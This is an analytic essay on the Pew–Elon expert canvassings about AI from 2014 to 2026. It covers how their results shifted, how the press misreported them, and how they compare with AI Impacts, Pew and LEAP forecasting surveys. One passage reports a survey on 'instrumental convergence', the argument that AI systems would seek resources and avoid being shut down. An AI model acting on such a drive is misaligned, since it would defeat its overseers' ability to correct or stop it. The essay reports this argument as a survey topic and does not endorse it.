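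Her evidence was that fewer students wanted to take Wellesley's introductory programming courses. But she added that the courses have a reputation for taking a lot of time and do not allow AI tools, so some students may be avoiding the workload rather than the subject. Her point about what companies have chosen to automate does not depend on the enrollment figures.

A senior foresight analyst for a national government, who remained anonymous, was more hopeful. The analyst expected AI to mostly assist workers rather than replace them, and to let curious people build deep knowledge of many subjects. People could also rehearse difficult conversations with a patient machine and learn to be kinder to one another. The question was whether AI would have changed being human for the better by 2035. The analyst suspected that the answer would eventually be "absolutely better", but by the middle of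 the century rather than by 2035, and was not sure that even 10% of the world's population would benefit by the early 2030s.

Ray Schroeder, a retired administrator at the University of Illinois Springfield, was even more hopeful. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Essays Part III*, he predicted that AI would make people less selfish by taking the greater good into account in every decision. He did not explain why the companies that sell AI would build it that way. The pessimists in 2023 had mainly doubted that they would.

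### What the answer options allow

Among respondents who took a side, 51% gave a positive general verdict on AI in the 2017 report, 63% in 2018 and 41% in 2025. Optimism appears to have risen and then fallen steeply, though the figures may not be directly comparable.

The figures cover different shares of the group. They describe three-quarters of those who answered in 2016, all of them in 2018, and only 39% in the 2025 report, so the 41% is a share of that 39%.

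The 2018 and 2025 results cannot show whether experts became more pessimistic, because the two surveys offered different options. Given the two options from 2018, the 23% of 2025 respondents who expected mostly harm and the 6% who expected little change would have had to answer that most people would not be better off. The 16% who expected mostly good would presumably have given the hopeful answer, and the other 50% could have chosen either. Depending on how they divided, the hopeful share of everyone with an opinion would have been between 17% and 69%, a range that includes the 63% from 2018.

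The questions also covered different subjects, so someone who expected AI to raise incomes but make people lonelier could answer the 2018 question as an optimist and the 2025 one as a pessimist.

### Cerf, Grudin and Chudakov

In 2014 Vint Cerf was confident that technology would go on creating jobs. Cerf (2025) was mostly concerned with reliability. He expected people to trust language models too much because they sound confident even when they are wrong. He was especially wary of AI agents that can act for their users, such as by moving money, since agents may misunderstand each other and one failure can set off others. He wanted agents to keep records that investigators could check, and compared the rules he thought necessary with those for cars. He also praised AI's uses in research, such as predicting the structure of proteins. He did not return to the number of jobs, so none of this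 contradicts his earlier answer.

Jonathan Grudin's views shifted further. In 2014, when he worked at Microsoft, he told Smith and colleagues that more jobs seemed likely to be created, since there was "no shortage of things that need to be done". By January 2025 he wrote that people might end up as drones, in the original sense of the insect. He cited studies in which AI made skilled workers more productive but took away parts of the work they enjoyed. He thought the people who would prosper were those who could carry out assigned tasks mechanically and did not miss creativity or company. The two views are consistent, since he still did not predict mass unemployment, but he now doubted that the jobs he had welcomed in 2014 would be worth having.

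Barry Chudakov has been more consistent. In the February 2023 report he described the relationship between people and machines as an argument in which people shout that they are in charge and the machines smile smugly. In his essay for the 2025 report he wrote that people and AI together could tackle complex problems better than either could alone. He also expected people to split themselves among so many AI agents and online personas that a divided self would become normal. The Imagining the Digital Future Center printed the hopeful remark under deep thinking and the alarming one under identity. A year later Chudakov argued that people who hand their thinking to AI also hand over their capacity to ask whether something is right.

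### Resilience in 2026

For the latest canvassing, in the winter of 2025–26, Anderson and Rainie (2026) asked experts how people would cope with AI. In *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, they reported that 82% of respondents expected AI to play a significantly larger role in people's lives within ten years, and 56% thought it would by then influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions. About half expected people to be somewhat to very resilient, while 45% expected them to be only a little resilient or not at all. Respondents were almost equally divided over whether people would be mostly satisfied with AI (33%), mostly dissatisfied (31%) or both in equal measure (33%).

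Many essayists expected most people to accept AI's influence passively and so to feel no need for resilience. Those who rated resilience low were therefore not always predicting suffering. Essayists who worried most about human agency saw this passivity as the problem. Alf Rehn of the University of Southern Denmark had written for the February 2023 report that AI would improve decisions but gradually reduce human agency. He now warned of a kind of resilience that looks like stability "but is actually surrender".

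Anderson drew the same conclusion from the essays. In a news release from the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), she said the central risk the experts described was a gradual transfer of agency, "not a single catastrophic AI event". The transfer would eventually make it harder for people and institutions to contest, or even notice, what had changed. She added that it could look like progress in the short term.

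Srinivasan Ramani, a computer scientist in the Internet Hall of Fame, disagreed, calling AI the surest way to a global catastrophe that humanity had yet invented. The canvassing asked about resilience, and people can be resilient only if they survive, so the question also favored essays about slow change and living with AI over many years. The same people might have written more about disasters if Anderson and Rainie had asked about the worst that could happen.

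The demand for institutions to act is harder to attribute to the questionnaire. Rainie called it one of the major surprises of the round, because he and Anderson had written their questions with individual resilience in mind. The law professor Fernando Barrio argued that personal toughness helps little when the systems that change a person's life are designed elsewhere. Rotenberg, who had expected strong laws in 2022, now defended bans on some uses of AI. He also wanted courts, regulators and professional bodies to handle challenges to automated decisions, since individuals cannot realistically find the errors in complex systems on their own. Other proposals included independent safety audits before release, areas of work reserved for humans, and pauses built into AI systems so that people think before accepting a recommendation.

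Anderson and Rainie wrote that "the vast majority" of respondents called for a coordinated response. None of the percentages in their summary measures this, so the claim seems to rest on the written answers, which only 251 of the 386 respondents gave. The researchers had also invited scholars of resilience, some of whom may study institutions professionally. The policy analyst Adam Thierer dissented, trusting people's capacity to cope and predicting that the AI transition would be humanity's "finest moment".

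Anderson and Rainie changed their minds about language models in 2026, when they accepted slight help from them. In the 2025 report they wrote that they had briefly tried the models and found them incapable of "doing anything as well as the humans preparing this report". Their respondents also used the models more in 2026, when 74% said they had written without any such help, down from 82% in 2025.

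Work, the subject of the first AI report, also came back as a theme. Anderson and Rainie wrote of a "work quake", with both economic hardship and a "psychological crisis of irrelevance" among people who had built their identity on a job. Otto Barten, founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, had already written in 2025 that many people are happy partly because they feel the world needs them, and that AI would probably end that. Scott Santens, who campaigns for a universal basic income, expected people who lost their jobs to blame themselves, since so many had learned to measure their worth by their work. Respondents in 2014 had mostly argued about whether there would be enough jobs, whereas Barten was concerned with the loss of feeling needed, which an income would not restore.

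Nigel Cameron, a former president of the Center for Policy on Emerging Technologies, predicted that governments would hide job losses by repeatedly lowering the retirement age. Official employment figures would remain relatively high while machines did more of the work, and would be an even poorer guide to the 2014 question than they are now.

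## How the reports were cited and how they compare with other surveys

### Percentages, names and warnings

Journalists who covered the canvassings usually reported a percentage, a famous name or a warning, and most did not mention that the respondents were a nonrandom sample. An exception was Radnovich (2014), who reported the 48% to 52% split on jobs in the Associated Press story *US study* and explained in the last line that the results represented only the people who chose to respond. Radnovich also wrote that the 52% expected technology to create more jobs than it destroyed, the same overstatement that Rainie and Anderson made three years later.

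Frick's (2014) *Harvard Business Review* column, *Experts have no idea if robots will steal your job*, treated the even split as a sign of ignorance. That doesn't follow, because a forced choice gives the same result whether everyone is guessing or half the group is 95% sure of one answer and the other half is 95% sure of the opposite. The column also left out the caveat and gave the number of respondents as 2,551, the total for the whole canvassing rather than for the question about jobs. The column, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Is your livelihood threatened by eternal rise of the robots*, contained a better reason to distrust forecasts. In 2004 two economists had expected driving to remain human work, and ten years later self-driving cars were well on their way.

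In *Fortune*'s *37% of Tech Experts Worry Artificial Intelligence Will Make Humanity Worse*, Kelleher (2018) called the respondents "AI experts surveyed by Pew Research" and did not mention the caveat, although few of the 979 respondents built AI systems. The headline also treated the 37% who had answered "not better off" as expecting people to be worse off. Kelleher did report in the first sentence that the majority was optimistic.

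Other outlets also led with the pessimists. VentureBeat opened with the same 37% and called the respondents "technologists". In an opinion column for The Washington Times (2018), Cheryl Chumley told readers to "pay attention to these Pew 37 percenters" and credited that group with proposals that had come from respondents in general. She also quoted a warning about more horrifying weapons from Erik Brynjolfsson, who was among the optimists. According to Elon University's *NPR, other media feature Imagining the Internet Center report*, the technology site Nextgov reported in 2017 that more than a third of respondents expected algorithms to do more harm than good. A slightly larger group of respondents expected more good than harm.

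Biometric Update's *AI industry deprioritizes ethics for profits through 2030* repeated Pew's warning that the 2021 ethics report was a non-scientific canvassing, but called the respondents "industry insiders", although most of them were not.

The researchers sometimes encouraged a dramatic reading. In the *Fortune* article *Huge A.I. study issues predictions about life in 2035*, Pastis (2023) quoted Anderson as saying that in 20 years of reports the experts' fears "have never before been so profound". She had been reading the essays throughout that time and may be right about them. The percentages can't confirm it, because none of the earlier AI rounds had asked whether respondents were more excited or more concerned. Pastis did break down the report's 79% figure, which is easily misread.

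Duffy's 2025 CNN article, *The 'father of the internet' and hundreds of tech experts worry*, put Vint Cerf in the headline and included an interview with him. An advantage of naming respondents is that reporters can call them and ask for more. Cerf told her that people were coming to depend on systems that all stop working without electricity. But readers can learn little about the other 300 respondents from his name, and Duffy left out the caveat. She also wrote that respondents expected mostly negative changes to twelve human traits and, a few lines later, mostly positive changes to three. The correct number of negative ones was nine.

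The Center Square, a news service, was more careful in 2026. It called the resilience study a "nonscientific canvass" and reported the number of invitations as well as the number of replies. By then the center that ran the study was also getting a lot of coverage for its polls of the American public. *Survey* (Sanchez, 2026), an article in *Inside Higher Ed*, was mainly about a poll of 1,505 adults, 55% of whom worried about people's ability to think critically as AI advances. It mentioned the experts' report from April as background.

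### Respondents as publicists

Some of the people who circulated the reports had helped write them. Clifford Lynch, director of the Coalition for Networked Information, which serves libraries and universities, announced the first Elon report on the coalition's mailing list the day it came out. Lynch (2024), in *Report "Experts Imagine the Impact of AI by 2040", Elon Univ*, disclosed that he was a contributor and said which chapter he was in.

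The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, used the 2017 report to support a position it already held. EPIC's *Pew Research Center Releases Report on Algorithms* (2017) quoted the theme on the need for "algorithmic literacy, transparency, and oversight" and added that the group had promoted algorithmic transparency for many years. Marc Rotenberg, then head of EPIC, was one of the report's respondents. The citation therefore isn't independent evidence that the report persuaded anyone.

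Announcements like these reach the professional circles from which Anderson and Rainie recruit. The Imagining the Digital Future Center also invites readers with relevant experience to volunteer by email for future studies. Someone who hears about a report from a colleague who contributed to it can become a respondent in the next round. This makes it easier to find willing experts but may also bring in people who share the contributors' concerns.

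### Use by governments

The center says it wants to inform "policy formation", but there is little sign that governments have relied on its reports. The US National Institute of Corrections, a federal agency that supports prisons and jails, lists Pew Research Center's 2021 ethics report in its online library. The institute compiles such material each year to show "what research indicates to be the trends in the corrections industry". The entry repeats the report's summary without applying it to prisons, and it doesn't show that anyone at the institute acted on the report.

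The Obama administration had a more obvious reason to use the canvassings, because the White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) covered much the same subject as the 2014 jobs report. Its reference list includes Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's study of how many jobs computers could take over, and a paper on the same subject from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, but none of the Pew–Elon reports. The White House economists wanted estimates they could plan with. They wrote, for instance, that unemployment insurance might need a significant upgrade if the number of jobs affected came close to Frey and Osborne's figure. The share of a nonrandom sample that expects a net loss of jobs can't be used to estimate how many people would need benefits.

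The canvassings may also appear in footnotes to documents from the Congressional Research Service, the European Parliament, UNESCO or the OECD, but a footnote to a general remark about AI would be weak evidence of influence. No law, regulation or other official decision can be traced to the reports. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's home page lists dozens of news stories about its work, but no government decision. Officials may have read the reports and changed their minds without citing them.

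### Three other ways to ask experts

Other researchers choose their experts differently and ask for other kinds of answers. AI Impacts, a research project, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences, and reported its autumn 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), McClain, Kennedy and colleagues at Pew asked AI experts and the American public many of the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel whose members give numerical probabilities for events that can later be checked. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the methods of this panel, known as LEAP.

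| Study | People asked | Replies | Type of question | Can the answers be scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI canvassings, 2014–2026 | Invited experts, mostly on the internet and its social effects | 301 to 2,551 per round | Opposed options or ratings, then an essay | Rarely |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Authors from six leading AI conferences and journals | 2,778, about 15% of those contacted | Probabilities and dates | Near-term milestones can; the largest risks cannot |
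| McClain and colleagues | US-based authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences; separately, a random sample of US adults | 1,013 experts and 5,410 adults | Opinions and expectations | Mostly not |
| *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* | Selected computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers, plus people with a record of accurate forecasting | 339 experts and 60 forecasters at launch | Probabilities and quantities, in regular rounds | Mostly yes |

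None of the main questions in the nine AI canvassings asked for the probability of human extinction or a date for human-level AI. The closest was a 2026 question about when AI would play a significantly larger role in people's lives. Besides the 82% who expected this within ten years, 13% expected it in 20 to 30 years, The Center Square reported. AI could come to play a significantly larger role through wider use of existing systems, so these answers aren't forecasts of human-level AI.

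Anderson and Rainie could have asked for both numbers from the start, as other researchers already had. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), whose first results came out in 2014, Müller and Bostrom asked experts when machines would reach a high level of general intelligence. The median respondent saw a one in two chance of this by 2040 to 2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075. Respondents also saw about a one in three chance that the outcome would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

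### Extinction and human-level AI

In the AI Impacts survey of people who work on AI, most respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, put the chance at 10% or more.

The respondents' dates were much less stable. They gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could fully take over every occupation only by 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates ought to be close together, and the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast. A similar group surveyed fourteen months earlier had given dates 13 to 48 years later than these, depending on the wording. Some of that change may be a reasonable response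 to ChatGPT, which came out between the two surveys.

About 85% of the people contacted did not answer. A list of conference authors makes it possible to calculate a true response rate, but not to know what the other authors would have said. Publishing in machine learning also doesn't make someone an expert on its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to gain resources and avoid being shut down. The least worried respondents tended to know the least about such ideas. Doug Hill made a similar complaint about the 2014 canvassing, that technologists were answering a question about labor markets.

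### Which experts are worried

McClain and colleagues found that 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The first Elon report seems to show experts as more pessimistic than the public. *What really worries people about AI* (Overly, 2024), published in Politico, reported that 70% of Elon's experts expected AI's effect on wealth inequality to be more negative than positive, compared with 37% of the public. The experts were also more worried than the public about elections (67% to 51%) and human rights (54% to 41%). Overly called the whole study a "poll", although only the public half was a poll.

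The questions differed, and someone can expect AI to be good for the country while making wealth less equal. The choice of experts probably matters too. Pew found its experts through AI conferences, where many people have built a career on the technology, while Elon's list favors people who study what the internet has done to society. Gender can't explain the canvassing respondents' pessimism. A large majority of them were men, and in Pew's survey, men with AI expertise were far more optimistic than women with AI expertise, by 63% to 36%.

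In both studies, the public was more worried about jobs than the experts were. In Elon's study, 55% of the public and 43% of the experts expected a negative effect, while in Pew's, 64% of the public and 39% of the experts expected fewer jobs. The agreement between the studies is more convincing than either result alone because the researchers recruited their experts in very different ways.

Pew's expert survey also has limits. It covered only people living in the United States, and it found them through conference programs, which leave out many engineers who never publish. Pew treated the results as describing only the experts who answered, much as Anderson and Rainie do. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2025), it also held 30 in-depth interviews with experts from the survey, which provided some of the reasoning behind the percentages.

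### Forecasts that can be wrong

LEAP's panelists forecast quantities that will eventually be measured. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in November 2024. That forecast will be easier to check than the answers to the 2014 question about jobs, because checking it doesn't require estimating what would have happened without AI.

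Some of the panel's forecasts already look poor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one version of the set. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* similarly compared forecasts from an AI Digest survey with the results a year later. Even when a panel is wrong, such comparisons show readers how far, and in which direction, to adjust its next forecast, which readers of the canvassings can rarely do.

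Forecasting questions can be badly worded too. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. A reader objected that this misreported the answers, because panelists had predicted what share of the panel would later choose each scenario, not how likely each scenario was. The scenario would also be hard to score if only part of it came true, for example if AI outcompeted every programmer but cured no cancers.

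The main advantage of a standing panel is that the same people answer each time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing, selection bias and anchoring (the pull of a number one has just seen) among the weaknesses of expert surveys. It suggests that putting repeated questions to a consistent panel may help separate real changes of opinion from noise. AI Impacts repeats its questions but draws on a similar pool of authors rather than a fixed panel, so some of the movement in its results could come from different people replying. Both the questions and the respondents change between canvassings.

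### What essays add and leave out

An essayist can object to a question or raise something the researchers had not considered, while a forecaster has to answer the question as written. In 2018 Andrew McLaughlin of Yale warned that the internet and AI bring large benefits quickly and harms that people may take decades to recognize. If he is right, even an accurate forecast for 2030 would make AI look better than it is. In 2023 the writer Howard Rheingold suggested judging a new technology by what users of 4chan, a message board popular with hackers, would do with it. Nobody can score or average that advice, but a company could use it before releasing a product.

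Essays are much worse at conveying how likely something is. In his 2023 answer, Jim Fenton, a veteran of internet engineering, wrote that a global dictatorship with surveillance everywhere "will" happen. But people often write that way about a possibility they want others to prevent, and the difference between a 5% and a 90% chance would matter a great deal to a government deciding what to do. Sorting essays into hopeful and worried ones can also hide mixed views that probabilities reveal. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction.

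Readers can partly check some of the essays' predictions. Judith Donath of Harvard wrote in 2018 that bots would facilitate "most social situations" by 2030 and that people would ask them what to wear and whom to marry. In May 2026 the Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had significant emotional or social interactions with language models. Donath predicted the direction correctly and early, but this level of use is still far from bots facilitating most social situations.

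The essayists also can't answer each other. In a Delphi study, another common way of consulting experts, participants see the group's anonymous answers and can revise their own. Anderson and Rainie print opposing arguments side by side, but a respondent who thinks the market will punish bad AI products never has to reply to one who thinks customers have no choice.

Forecasters have recently begun to address topics the essayists wrote about. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in LEAP's eighth round, in April and May 2026, panelists assessed how AI would affect people's ability to solve problems, make difficult decisions, form meaningful relationships and think creatively. Several of these abilities were on Elon's list of twelve traits the year before. The panel can show whether the same experts become more or less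 worried about them over time. Scoring the answers will be harder because there is no agreed measure of whether people have become worse at forming relationships, or of how much AI contributed.
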